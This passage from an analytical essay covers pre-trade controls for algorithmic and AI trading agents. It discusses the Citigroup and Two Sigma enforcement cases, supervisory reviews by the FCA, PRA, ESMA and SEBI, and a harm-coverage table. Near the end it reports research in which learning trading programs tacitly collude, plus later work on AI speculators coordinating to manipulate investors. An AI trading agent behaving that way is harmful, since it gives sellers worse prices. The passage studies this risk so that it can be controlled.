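On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader at Citigroup's London broker wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for value. According to the FCA, this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. The value shown on the screen should have exposed the mistake, but a data feed was down. The system used a price of −1 and so showed a value of −58,000,000, which was close enough to what the trader expected.

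A pop-up then presented 711 warnings in one list, with 18 lines visible. Some came from hard blocks and most from soft blocks, and the trader could override all the soft ones with one click, without scrolling down. The $100 million soft block on a basket's total value was triggered, but because of the missing data it produced only a message that the value could not be found. A final confirmation box showed the correct total of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

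| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single orders stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected more | 7 | $7 billion |
| Controls suspended further orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| No control suspended the rest | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was spreading the sales over the day, so it had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the order about 14 minutes later. A broad index of European shares outside the UK fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

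The controls stopped or suspended more than 90% of the basket by value, but the rest still did considerable damage. No hard block applied to the basket's total value. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since May 2013, but the bank had never extended it to London. London had a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that bypassed the trading algorithms. The FCA concluded that either block would have stopped the whole basket had it applied. The $2 billion limit on a single order was too high to be effective.

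Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since.

Monitoring failed too. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not escalate 284 alerts about large incoming orders. While the basket was trading, that desk was calling colleagues and reading newswires to find out why the market was falling. A separate monitoring team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, according to the PRA. The team raised the matter by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

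Both design and operation failed, but the warnings worked as Citigroup had built them. The system issued the alerts, accepted the override and passed the orders on. A compliance check on that step would have found nothing wrong, because the trader was allowed to override the alerts.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, each after a 30% discount for settling. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, describes the case as the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The FCA (2024) says the firm did not dispute its findings.

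### Two Sigma

Two Sigma is a New York investment adviser that uses computer models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025 the SEC (2025) announced that the firm had settled charges of failing to reasonably address known vulnerabilities in those models, and of related compliance and supervision failures. Employees had recognised the vulnerabilities by March 2019, but the firm did not address them until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee changed more than a dozen models without authorisation, which led Two Sigma to make investment decisions for clients that it would not otherwise have made.

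At the other three firms, someone could have seen that individual orders or their total size were wrong. In this case, every order may have been ordinary in size and price. A pre-trade control checks whether an order is dangerous, not whether the model should have chosen that trade, so even very good limits on size, price and position would probably have let all the orders through.

Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the client funds and accounts that were harmed and agreed to pay $90 million in civil penalties, which also settled a separate charge under the SEC's whistleblower protection rule. The firm failed in design, because it had no adequate written procedures for a weakness it knew about, and in operation, because it failed to supervise the employee who exploited that weakness.

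### The hindsight objection

A firm might object that findings like these prove little, because a missing control is obvious once a loss has happened. Knight's loss required an abandoned function, a moved counter, a reused flag and a missed server, and few reviewers would have anticipated that combination. After any accident, someone can name a check that would have stopped it, so this standard would make every policy that fails inadequate.

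The objection is right that a loss alone does not show that a policy was inadequate. If the tolerance is one harmful day in a thousand, a firm exactly at that level has an adequate policy but still has a 22% chance of at least one harmful day in a 250-day year.

A harmful day is still evidence that a firm's policy is inadequate. Suppose that one policy in ten is inadequate and allows harm on one day in 50, while the others allow it on one day in a thousand. If a supervisor picks a firm and it has a harmful day, the chance that its policy is inadequate rises from 10% to about 69%. That is a good reason to investigate but a poor reason to impose a fine, because almost a third of the firms fined on that basis would have had adequate policies.

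The usual reply is that supervisors judge a policy by what the firm knew, or could have measured, before the loss. The four cases support this to different degrees.

The Merrill Lynch case supports this best. A reviewer could see that a limit of 5 million shares was too high for a stock that trades 79,000 shares a day by comparing the two numbers, and Merrill had both every morning. The Two Sigma case is nearly as clear, because the firm's employees had known of the vulnerabilities for more than four years before it addressed them.

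Citigroup had many earlier warnings. In August 2020 the PRA wrote to the firms it regulates, including Citigroup, about the importance of automated hard and soft blocks on large trades. That same month, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode soft blocks, so erroneous orders might "potentially cause market disruption". In November a trader on the same desk clicked through a warning in the same pop-up and explained that traders saw it often. In May 2021 a software fault switched off a check on duplicate orders, and the firm generated more than a million child orders in one stock. On another system, traders had changed the maximum order value and similar settings about 985 times in 14 months without the approval the bank's policy required.

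However, a large bank's files contain reassuring findings as well as warnings. One internal audit in 2018 rated the equities business's controls 88% effective. Another, in November 2020, found the automated pre-trade checks in electronic execution well designed and working. The PRA reports both audits and acknowledges that Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the issues its reviewers had raised. Four years of audits will contain a finding that matches almost any accident, and an investigator who already knows what happened will naturally pick it out.

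The comparison with New York is much harder to dismiss, because the bank had recognised the risk of an oversized basket, built a control for it and run that control for nine years on a desk doing the same kind of work. By contrast, raising the price control's threshold in March 2020 may well have been sensible, and the FCA chiefly criticised the bank for leaving it unreviewed for two years.

The case against Knight rests partly on hindsight, because it cites emails whose importance was clear only afterwards. The SEC noted that, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned "Power Peg disabled". It found that a procedure for acting on such messages could have prevented the losses. But Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them.

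But the finding would stand without the emails. The market access rule had required an automatic capital threshold since 2011. In October of that year, one of Knight's desks traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems. A reviewer in early 2012 could have raised that question without knowing about Power Peg.

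The dates and fine calculations are also evidence that the authorities were not simply punishing the loss. The SEC found that Knight's controls had been inadequate since July 2011, a year before the accident. The FCA based Citigroup's fine on the £480.8 million of revenue that the relevant desks had earned since May 2013, when New York got its basket limit. It took 15% of that figure, reduced the result by 45% for mitigating factors, and applied the settlement discount. The $48 million loss did not enter the calculation directly, but the FCA counted it among the factors that suggest a less serious breach.

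All four firms settled, so no court had to decide whether their controls were reasonably designed or effective. Each case was also published only after harm had occurred, so we can't tell from them how many other firms had similar gaps without the same harm. There may be quite a few. ESMA and national supervisors reviewed pre-trade controls across the EU in 2024, following the flash crash of May 2022, and found that most firms had them, but that the way firms implemented and governed them often differed and was not always robust.

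A supervisor can avoid the problem of hindsight by judging a policy before it fails. The example policy has caused no loss, but reading it beside Rule 15c3-5 and the Knight order already reveals two weaknesses. It has no check for duplicate orders, which a US broker would need. It also does not say whether the position limit counts orders sent but not yet filled, an omission the SEC criticised in Knight's position limits. Suppose it doesn't count them, and the agent holds 190,000 shares and sends twenty orders to buy 10,000 more each. The software compares each order with the current holding and accepts it, because each would bring the holding only to the 200,000-share limit. If the market then fills all twenty, the agent holds 390,000 shares, almost twice its limit, even though every check worked as coded.

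## How supervisors examine a policy

To judge trading policies before they fail, supervisors choose some firms and usually start by reading what those firms have written about themselves. They also ask for data, meet staff and perhaps visit, then give feedback and sometimes impose a remedy.

Much of this work checks whether the policy contains everything the law requires. That doesn't settle whether the policy is good enough, since Merrill Lynch had the required kinds of controls and had set them uselessly high. At most stages, though, the supervisor can also ask about compliance and adequacy. For the example policy, the questions might be these:

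| Stage | Question about compliance | Question about adequacy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | Which version of the policy was in force, and who approved it? | Why is 10,000 shares the right limit for one order? |
| Data request | Did any order above 10,000 shares reach the exchange? | How far did the price move after the agent's largest permitted purchases? |
| Meeting | Who changed a limit this year, and with whose permission? | What would the agent do if its price feed froze? |
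| Visit | Does the size check stop a test order for 12,000 shares? | What stops twenty test orders for 10,000 shares each? |
| Remedy | Has the firm made the change it promised? | Would that change have prevented the problem? |

### Choosing the firms

In August 2023 the FCA wrote to the chief executives of principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, about its focus on algorithmic trading, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). The FCA then chose ten large, medium and small firms that trade in different ways for its review.

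After the flash crash of May 2022, ESMA chose one subject, pre-trade controls, and joined national supervisors in sending questionnaires about it to a sample of EU firms. ESMA (2024) then announced a common supervisory action, in which national supervisors examine the same subject during the same period. They carried it out in 2024, although *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, dates it to 2022.

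The supervisors looked at how firms set the levels of their controls, how they used hard and soft blocks, and how the controls fitted with credit and risk limits. They also covered monitoring, governance and trading that firms had outsourced to countries outside the EU. The questions about levels come closest to testing whether a policy is adequate. ESMA announced the outcome in July 2025 in a press release, reprinted as Mondo Visione's *ESMA Finds Convergence Opportunities For Pre-Trade Controls* (2025), which gave no figures for firms or limits. Its guidance followed in February 2026, nearly four years after the crash. A review that takes this long can improve future policies, but it won't catch a badly set limit soon after a firm introduces it.

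### Reading the self-assessment

Article 9 of RTS 6 requires a firm to base its yearly validation report on a self-assessment. The self-assessment covers the firm's systems, algorithms and strategies, its governance and approval arrangements, its business continuity plans, and its overall compliance with Article 17 of MiFID II. A supervisor can get this evidence with little effort because the firm has to produce it anyway.

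ESMA wants the self-assessment to state, for each relevant article of RTS 6, whether the firm considers itself compliant, and to give clear reasons for the overall verdict. It expects national supervisors to check that the risk function leads the work, internal audit reviews it and senior management approves it. This keeps the trading desk from assessing itself, though everyone involved still works for the firm.

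An article-by-article format makes omissions easy to spot. If a firm leaves out a required pre-trade control because it doesn't suit the strategy or because another control already serves the same purpose, ESMA expects the self-assessment to justify the decision. The example policy has no repetition throttle, so its owner would have to add one or explain in writing why the agent doesn't need it.

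The format is less useful for judging whether a limit is set at the right level. An entry on order size might read "Compliant: the firm applies a maximum order volume," which is true of the example policy and would have been true of Merrill Lynch. The firm could more usefully write that 10,000 shares is half of one per cent of a day's volume, that the largest legitimate order last year was for 8,000, and that the check stopped four orders, all of them mistakes. These figures are invented, but a supervisor could test real ones like them. ESMA asks firms to support the levels of their controls with quantitative data and to record how often each control is triggered.

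ESMA also tells supervisors to look at how the self-assessment deals with artificial intelligence. The firm must be able to explain how AI affects its algorithms' decisions, which may be hard if its agent runs on another company's language model.

### The policy that the PRA asks for

The PRA starts with the policy. It reviewed firms between November 2014 and March 2017 and found that their governance frameworks did not adequately capture all of their algorithmic trading, according to Corporate Law and Governance (2018). Its supervisory statement SS5/18, in force since June 2018, expects every firm it supervises that trades by algorithm to have an algorithmic trading policy. Besides listing the controls and their owners, the policy must define what the firm counts as an algorithm and identify where in the firm algorithmic trading happens, so that the firm knows which algorithms need limits.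 It must also prescribe how staff approve, test and retire algorithms.

The PRA also asks about adequacy fairly directly, by expecting the risk function to report separately on the risks that arise if the trading system works as intended and those that arise if it doesn't. A firm that considers only malfunctions will miss the harm that its system could do while obeying every rule. Before anyone approves an algorithm, the trading, risk and control functions must each sign off on the risks relevant to them, under both normal and "severe but plausible" conditions.

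SS5/18 also lists minimum controls, including one against stale data and limits on order and position size that take account of market liquidity. The example policy has no check for stale data, and its 10,000-share limit does not change with liquidity. A PRA examiner could raise both points without reviewing any trades.

### Data, meetings and visits

With trading data, a supervisor can check the firm's reasoning against what happened. Even a small request can be useful. For each stock, the supervisor could ask for the maximum order size and divide it by the average daily volume, which would have exposed Merrill Lynch's limit of 63 days' trading. The firm could also report how many orders each hard block stopped and how many of those turned out to be legitimate. Examinations could easily neglect these false blocks because they don't harm anyone outside the firm.

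The supervisor can use a meeting to check whether the people responsible for a control understand it. A quick test is to ask a compliance officer, with no trader in the room to help, why the price collar is 5%. At some of the ten firms the FCA reviewed, compliance staff knew too little to challenge the traders much.

The PRA expects firms to test their kill switches periodically, including how fast they act, and an inspector can ask for a demonstration of the controls during a visit. But a demonstration usually involves an order that the policy forbids, so it mostly tests whether the controls work. To judge whether the policy is adequate, the inspector has to use a test system to try orders that the policy allows and see how much damage those orders could do.

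### What the FCA found at ten firms

For the FCA's review, published on 21 August 2025, its staff first read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents. They considered whether the firm had addressed every aspect of RTS 6, how good the self-assessment was, and what evidence supported its conclusions. They then used a data request and meetings to examine particular areas more closely.

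Self-assessments had improved since the FCA's previous review in 2018. Some firms had external auditors review theirs and tracked the resulting recommendations. Many kept an inventory that described what each algorithm was meant to do. This helps reviewers notice when an agent stays within its limits but does something nobody planned.

Most of the weaknesses were in documentation and oversight. Some firms had out-of-date policies or were slow to fix deficiencies they had already identified. Some self-assessments left out whole subjects, such as the outsourcing of IT or the training of compliance staff. Some firms' simulations did not appear to cover a wide range of market scenarios.

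The FCA nevertheless found that all ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. It isn't clear how much this finding shows. The FCA says controls must be "adequate and robust" and "set at appropriate levels", so it seems to mean more than that the controls existed. But it also reports that firms adjusted their controls to the type of algorithm and asset class "in most cases", which implies that some did not. If some firms had also tested their algorithms against only a narrow range of conditions, their own records can't have contained much evidence of how the limits would perform in other conditions.

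The FCA's finding most likely means that every firm had the required controls and that the FCA saw no limit it considered clearly wrong. This concerns legal adequacy, which fits the review's stated purpose of assessing compliance with RTS 6. It is a weaker finding than that each policy kept the chance of harm below a stated tolerance. The published review doesn't include any limits or counts of blocked orders, or describe the FCA testing a control itself. The FCA may well have seen such evidence privately. It released its data request that September in response to a freedom of information request, but the questions alone don't show how good the answers were.

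### Feedback and remedies

The FCA gave all ten firms individual feedback. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it also required two firms to provide attestations, formal statements in which a senior person vouches that the firm has taken, or will take, a particular step. At the time of that reply, the FCA had sent no further data requests since finishing the review.

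An attestation gives one person a strong reason to make sure the work gets done, but whether it improves adequacy depends on what that person promises. Someone could truthfully attest that every control now has a named owner while all the limits remain too high. Attesting that the firm has compared every size limit with current market volume and lowered those above 1% would do more to improve adequacy, and a supervisor could check it.

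If the FCA doubts a firm's account, it can commission a review by an outside expert, called a "skilled person", under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The FCA's *Information on S166 notices for RTS 22 transaction reporting or market surveillance* (2025) confirms that it has used this power over suspected failings in trade reporting and market surveillance. An expert with several weeks inside the firm can rerun calculations that a supervisor would otherwise have to take on trust. The remaining remedies are fines and consultants' reviews, which Knight and Citigroup faced after the harm had happened.

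### Approval before use

In the EU and the UK, a firm's own staff approve each algorithm, and the supervisor may examine it later or not at all. India adds an outside check before the first trade. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular from the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), requires a broker to get the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers to retail customers, and again for any change. Every order carries an identifier issued by the exchange, so the exchange can trace the order and, if necessary, switch off the algorithm that placed it.

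SEBI first planned to start its framework in August 2025, but brokers and vendors needed more time. It then set milestones, barred brokers that missed them from signing up new retail customers for algorithmic trading, and applied the framework to all brokers from 1 April 2026 (SEBI, 2025).

The exchanges test the algorithms in simulation and can register simple ones faster. SEBI treats an algorithm as a "black box" if its user doesn't know the logic and can't replicate it, which seems to include most agents built on language models. The provider of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on the algorithm and confirm to the exchange that it has done so, but it doesn't have to submit the report. If the logic changes, the provider must register the algorithm again.

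Tiwari (2025) reported that an investor who writes an algorithm for personal use needs to register it only if it sends more than 10 orders a second. That threshold does not depend on order size. An unregistered algorithm sending 10 orders a second, each for 10,000 shares, could reach the example policy's limit of 200,000 shares in two seconds. The broker's own risk controls still apply and would have to stop it.

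Approval in advance covers every algorithm above the threshold, whereas the FCA looked at ten firms, and the exchange knows what is running before anything goes wrong. The exchange can also impose rules on all algorithms at once. For example, NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025), from India's National Stock Exchange, confirms that algorithms may not send market orders, which trade at whatever price is available. This ban removes one way for a faulty agent to trade at an absurd price.

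But the approval covers only the algorithm as it was on the day of the test. It wouldn't have prevented Knight's accident, because the technician would still have missed a server after the exchange approved the new software. Approval also takes time, so a firm that finds a bug may have to choose between running the faulty version and not trading. The problem is worse for an agent whose language model the vendor updates every few weeks, if each update counts as a change in logic. In November 2026, SEBI was preparing separate guidelines on AI, according to Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026).

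A later review can draw on months of real trading, including the orders that the controls blocked. If the firm survives until then, this gives much better evidence than is available at approval about whether a limit is set at the right level. A supervisor can use both approval and later review. Approval seems most useful for finding out which algorithms exist and keeping the means to stop them, and later review for judging the levels of the limits.

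### Algorithms from vendors and agents that belong to customers

When a firm uses a vendor's algorithm, the supervisor examines the firm's policy. ESMA holds the firm "fully and solely responsible", and a contract can't transfer that responsibility. The firm must understand the algorithm well enough to oversee it, have access to its test records, and be able to stop it without the vendor's consent. The firm can't simply adopt the vendor's settings for pre-trade controls, because the vendor doesn't know how much risk the firm is willing to bear.

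The FCA found that firms using third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and that some lacked a good technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the software. A firm without that understanding can show that it followed its policy, but it can say little about whether the policy suits the algorithm.

If a customer's algorithm trades through a firm's connection to the exchange, ESMA makes the firm responsible for ensuring that the customer complies. If the customer is itself an authorised investment firm, it is also responsible, and its own national supervisor oversees it. If not, the firm providing the connection is solely responsible. In either case, a supervisor can examine at least one policy.

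In India, a vendor acts as the broker's agent, and the broker is responsible for all orders that come through its connection, as Finsec Law explains. Vendors' algorithms must run on the broker's servers. Investors who write their own algorithms may run them at home from a fixed internet address. In that case, the National Stock Exchange (NSE) holds the investor responsible for the profit or loss and the broker responsible for the risk controls. On 20 November 2026, the exchange told brokers not to give this home access to customers who use a vendor's ready-made algorithm, according to Akila News' Gujarati report *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (2026).

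The position in the United States is less settled. On 27 May 2026 the broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an AI agent to a dedicated account and trade shares with it. Robinhood (2026) warns that such agents may misinterpret instructions and be hard to stop in real time. It classes the agents as third-party tools that it doesn't control, supervise or audit, and customers accept all the risk of the agents' trades, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026).

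Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of the House of Representatives sent the SEC 13 questions about such services that June and requested answers by the end of July. They asked whether a customer's decision to use an outside agent changes, limits or removes any of the broker's duties. They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and whether the SEC had required or recommended guardrails such as limits on funding, positions and order size.

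A retail customer's trading policy may be no more than a few sentences typed to a chatbot, and no supervisor will examine thousands of those for adequacy. The obvious alternative is to examine the broker's controls, some of which the market access rule already requires where the broker trades directly on an exchange. These controls can stop an order that is far too large for the account or the market, but they can't establish whether the agent understood what its owner wanted.

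Foster and Sherman also raised the possibility that many agents trained on similar data will make the same trade at the same time. Together, the agents could then push the price down even if every account stayed within adequate limits. Examiners would never find this by examining one customer's policy, though they might by examining the broker. The PRA already expects risk functions to manage the concentration created when several counterparties use similar algorithmic strategies.

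### Small samples, firms' own accounts and proportionality

The FCA's finding about ten firms is weak evidence about other firms. Suppose the ten were a random sample from a large group, and the FCA would certainly have recognised an inadequate policy. Even if all ten passed, up to about 26% of the group could still have inadequate policies, at 95% confidence. If the FCA would have recognised an inadequate policy only half the time, the figure rises to about 52%. Outsiders also have reason not to read too much into the result because the FCA didn't present its sample as random and published the review to help firms improve.

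Relying on the firm's own account is a more serious weakness. A supervisor who read only Knight's assessment of its own controls would probably have agreed that they were adequate. Supervisors have fair reasons to rely on a firm's account, since nobody outside the firm knows its systems as well, and a supervisor who rebuilt the analysis from scratch could examine very few firms. But they can also compare the firm's figures with the exchange's records of its orders, which the firm doesn't write.

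Supervisors and firms are both short of expertise. ESMA suggests that national supervisors turn its briefing into checklists and training material for their staff. A checklist helps an inexperienced examiner notice a missing control, but it helps less in deciding whether an order limit of 10,000 shares is too high, because that takes some knowledge of how the market absorbs orders.

Supervisors often appeal to proportionality, the principle that small, simple firms should face lighter demands. The FCA accepted that medium-sized and small firms wrote less detailed self-assessments than large ones. A firm with one simple algorithm doesn't need a bank's committees, and examining it takes time that supervisors could spend on a firm as large as Knight Capital.

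The argument works better for paperwork than for limits. A small firm's mistaken order moves a thinly traded stock just as far as a large firm's order of the same size. ESMA seems to recognise this, since it lets the extent of testing vary with complexity but wants every order to pass pre-trade controls, regardless of the order's size or how often the firm trades. Supervisors could similarly compare every firm's size limits with market volume, which takes little more than a spreadsheet, and keep meetings and visits for the few firms whose numbers look odd.

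## Checking that the policy covers the harms the agent could cause

To find rules that the policy is missing, a reviewer has to list the harms the agent could cause and identify the control that deals with each one. Comparing the firm's existing size limits with market volume won't reveal missing limits. The reviewer can record the results in a coverage table, with a row for each harm and columns for the controls that prevent it, detect it if prevention fails, and limit the damage.

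### Building the table

The list of harms comes partly from past accidents and partly from what the particular agent can do. For example, an agent that can only buy will never trade with itself, but one that reads the news may act on a false story. The seven harms below, listed with example controls, are a reasonable starting list for software that sends its own orders.

| Harm | Prevents it | Detects it | Limits the damage |
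|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous order | Limits on size and price | Comparison of each order with the instruction behind it | Cancellation of whatever has not yet traded |
| Runaway loop | Cap on total shares traded; repetition throttle | Comparison of shares ordered with shares requested | Kill switch |
| Excessive position | Position limit that counts unfilled orders | Regular check against the broker's records | Plan for reducing the position slowly |
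| Disorderly prices | Cap on the agent's share of market volume | Alert when the price moves sharply while the agent trades | Automatic pause |
| Manipulation | Conduct rules, including a ban on trading with itself | Surveillance of orders and cancellations | Suspension until compliance staff have reviewed the orders |
| Trading on bad data | Block on all orders when the latest price is too old | Comparison with a second data feed | Cancellation of orders based on the bad price |
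| Failure to stop | Stop control that the agent cannot alter | Alert if any order follows a stop | Disconnection by the broker |

Failure to stop means the agent keeps trading after a rule requires it to stop or a person tells it to. It needs its own row because most of the other rows rely on some kind of stop in their last column.

A reviewer should enter a control only after describing a sequence of orders that the control would stop or reveal, and checking that the control is switched on. Knight Capital could have entered its $2 million account limit in the row for excessive positions, even though no program enforced the limit. An alert also needs someone to act on it, which Citigroup lacked.

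An empty row counts as a finding that the policy is inadequate, even if the agent has followed every rule in it. In the earlier notation, P contains a class of harmful sequences, and only the agent's usual behavior keeps the agent from carrying them out. The firm may reply that the agent can't cause this harm, or that its usual behavior is reliable enough to meet the tolerance, but the firm then has to provide evidence. Pointing to the broker's or the exchange's controls is a weaker reply, because the firm doesn't set them.

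A full row is much weaker evidence than an empty one. Merrill Lynch's limits would have filled several cells, so the reviewer still has to check the level of each limit.

### The example policy's table

| Harm | Prevents it | Detects it | Limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erroneous order | Limits of 10,000 shares and 5% | Loss check, if the order is costly | Trading stops at a loss of $250,000 |
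| Runaway loop | Nothing (the rate limit only slows it) | Loss check, if the loop loses money | Trading stops at a loss of $250,000 |
| Excessive position | Limit of 200,000 shares | Loss check, if the position loses money | Trading stops at a loss of $250,000 |
| Disorderly prices | Size, price and position limits, in part | Nothing | Nothing |
| Manipulation | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Trading on bad data | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
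| Failure to stop | Nothing | Nothing | Position limit, in part |

Two rows are empty, so the policy fails this check before anyone reviews the orders. The rows that look partly filled also have gaps.

The policy caps the agent's net position but not the total number of shares it buys and sells. An agent that alternately buys and sells 10,000 shares never holds more than 10,000, but at 100 orders a second it can send orders for 2 million shares, an average day's volume, in two seconds. The loss rule is a poor substitute for a cap on the total. If the agent keeps buying at one cent above the price at which it sells, each pair of orders loses $100, so it would have to trade 50 million shares to lose $250,000. It could send those orders in 50 seconds, and the loss program might not run until ten seconds later. In practice, the market would run out of shares at those prices long before that,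 and the price would start to fluctuate erratically, which is the harm the policy should prevent.

The policy also has no rule on stale data. A frozen price feed undermines the price rule, as an earlier example showed. It also undermines the loss rule, because the loss program needs a current price to value the agent's shares. Suppose the agent holds 200,000 shares, the feed freezes at $50 and the market falls to $44. The true loss is $1.2 million, nearly five times the limit, but the program still calculates a loss of zero. A reviewer should therefore also check each control in the table for any single fault that would disable several cells. Here, one bad feed can disable all six cells that the loss rule fills.

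The policy also doesn't stop the agent from trading with itself. If one part of its strategy offers to sell at $50 while another part bids $50, the exchange may match the two orders. The agent's position doesn't change and it loses only the fees, so the trade triggers neither the position limit nor the loss rule. Other traders see the trade and may overestimate interest in the stock. Many exchanges offer a function that cancels one of the two orders, but a firm has to opt in.

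The last large gap is that the policy has no conduct rule. Suppose the agent offers 90,000 shares for sale in nine orders slightly above the market price, planning to cancel them all before any are filled. Another trader mistakes the orders for heavy selling and lowers their own price. The agent buys 5,000 shares from that trader, then cancels all nine orders. Every order is within the limits on size, price, rate and position. A surveillance program could raise an alert when large orders on one side of the market are repeatedly cancelled just after a trade on the other side. Before the agent trades with real money, tests in a simulated market can also show how often it does this.

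The policy requires trading to stop at a loss of $250,000, but it doesn't specify whether the software also cancels orders waiting in the order book, or who may stop the agent manually.

Adding a control for every harm can also block useful trading. An agent that makes money by continually offering to buy and sell may legitimately trade many times its position limit in a day, and a tight cap on total shares traded would prevent this. The reviewer should therefore record next to each new control how much useful trading it would stop.

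### Why harm to the market gets left out

The empty and half-empty rows in the example mostly concern harm to other people. This is common, I think because a firm writes its policy around what it can lose. Its accounts record its own profit and loss to the cent, but not the losses of other traders.

Harming other traders can even move the agent further from triggering the loss rule. Suppose the agent sells 200,000 borrowed shares at $49 on average and drives the price from $50 to $47. It now has a paper profit of $400,000, so the loss rule won't stop it, while anyone who had to sell at $47 that morning has lost money because of the agent. Manipulation is profitable when it works, so a firm that judges its controls by its own losses won't notice the problem.

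The people who write the policy also hear very little from the people the agent harms. Clients complain about bad prices, but traders on the other side of the market rarely know whose agent moved the price. A simple remedy is to add a column to the table for who bears the loss, so the reviewer can quickly see if every control protects the firm and none protects other traders. The firm can also measure effects beyond its own gains and losses, such as how far the price moved while the agent was trading and how much of that move reversed afterwards.

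### Programs that learn to collude

A harm can also be missing from the table because nobody thought the agent was capable of it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested whether trading programs that cannot communicate can learn to hold back from competing with one another without being told to.

The simulated market has a new asset in each period. Two or more speculators know its true value. A "noise trader" buys or sells at random, and a group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total of the speculators' and the noise trader's orders, but not who sent what, and sets a price that balances pricing errors against the cost of holding shares.

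If the asset is worth v, its average value is m, and each share bought raises the price by λ, then each of n competing speculators buys (v − m) / ((n + 1)λ) shares. Members of a perfect cartel would each buy only (v − m) / (2nλ). Take two speculators, an asset usually worth $50 but worth $53 today, and a price that rises by $1 for every 10,000 shares bought:

| What the two speculators do | Shares each buys | Price | Profit for each |
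|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 10,000 | $52.00 | $10,000 |
| Both hold back | 7,500 | $51.50 | $11,250 |
| One breaks ranks | 11,250 and 7,500 | $51.88 | $12,656 and $8,438 |

Both speculators earn more if they both hold back, but each is tempted to buy more. Holding back also leaves the price further below the true value of $53, so whoever sells to the speculators gets less. The example policy would allow every purchase in the table, although the agent would have to split the one for 11,250 shares. Its size limit doesn't prevent this collusion, because the collusive orders are smaller than the competitive ones.

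Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a basic form of learning by trial and error. Each program keeps a table of estimated values, Q, for every order size x in every situation s. A situation consists of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, x) + α × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation).

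The learning rate α was 0.01 in the main experiments, and ρ, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. The programs mostly chose orders at random at first, then increasingly chose whichever order had the highest estimate. Each experiment had 1,000 separate runs, and a run ended only when no program had changed its strategy for a million periods.

The programs earned profits above the competitive level across a wide range of settings, and they did so in two ways. The first occurred when there was little random trading and many investors ignored the news, so prices revealed fairly well how the other programs had traded. The programs learned to hold back after a moderate price move and to trade aggressively after a sharp one. The aggressive trading punishes any program that stops holding back, even though no program has a model of its rivals.

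In noisier markets, or with few such investors, the programs traded cautiously because their learning was biased. When a program placed a large order and the noise trader happened to trade in the same direction, the program lost heavily, set a very low estimate for the profit from large orders, and rarely tried them again. When the noise trader traded the other way, the program overestimated that profit, but it then placed large orders often enough to correct the mistake. Because only the underestimates lasted, all the programs became too cautious, and together they profited from it. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

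Under both mechanisms, more collusion made the market less liquid and prices less accurate, and collusion increased when there were fewer speculators. Reducing the amount of random trading strengthened the first mechanism but weakened the second, so a supervisor can't assume that calm markets are safe from both.

It is uncertain how much of this would happen in a real market, and the paper calls the simulations a proof of concept. The runs took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second and 6.5 trading hours a day, even the fastest would need more than three years, and the market's participants and their habits would have to stay the same throughout. Real markets also have many more than two informed traders.

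Firms don't have to train their programs in the live market, which weakens the objection about slow learning. Dou and colleagues note that hedge funds often train programs in simulated markets, and their own computers finished all 1,000 runs of an experiment within six hours. A program could therefore learn its caution before it starts trading on the exchange, but that caution may not last. Under the second mechanism, each program is passing up profit that a better learner could take, so competition would probably erode the caution. The first mechanism looks more durable because programs that break ranks are punished, but a program that learned to punish one set of rivals may not recognise the behaviour of another. The experiments also provide little evidence about agents built on language models, which don't learn from a table of this kind.

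Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the abstract of the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This is a fair point about blame. Dou and colleagues agree that such conduct falls outside current antitrust enforcement, because enforcers look for communication or shared intent. They also accept that some earlier researchers would not count the second mechanism as collusion. But the conduct still belongs in a coverage table, which lists harms, because sellers get a worse price whether or not it counts as collusion.

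The evidence justifies including a row for learned collusion, but not assuming that real agents are doing it. A firm could check whether its agent trades less than the agent's own forecast justifies, and whether it turns aggressive after sharp price moves. The row is still hard to fill because the firm can't easily see whether its rivals' agents do the same, although a supervisor with everyone's orders can. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) reports newer work by Dou and Goldstein on a related danger, in which informed AI speculators coordinate to manipulate investors who buy because prices are rising.

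### When many agents trade alike

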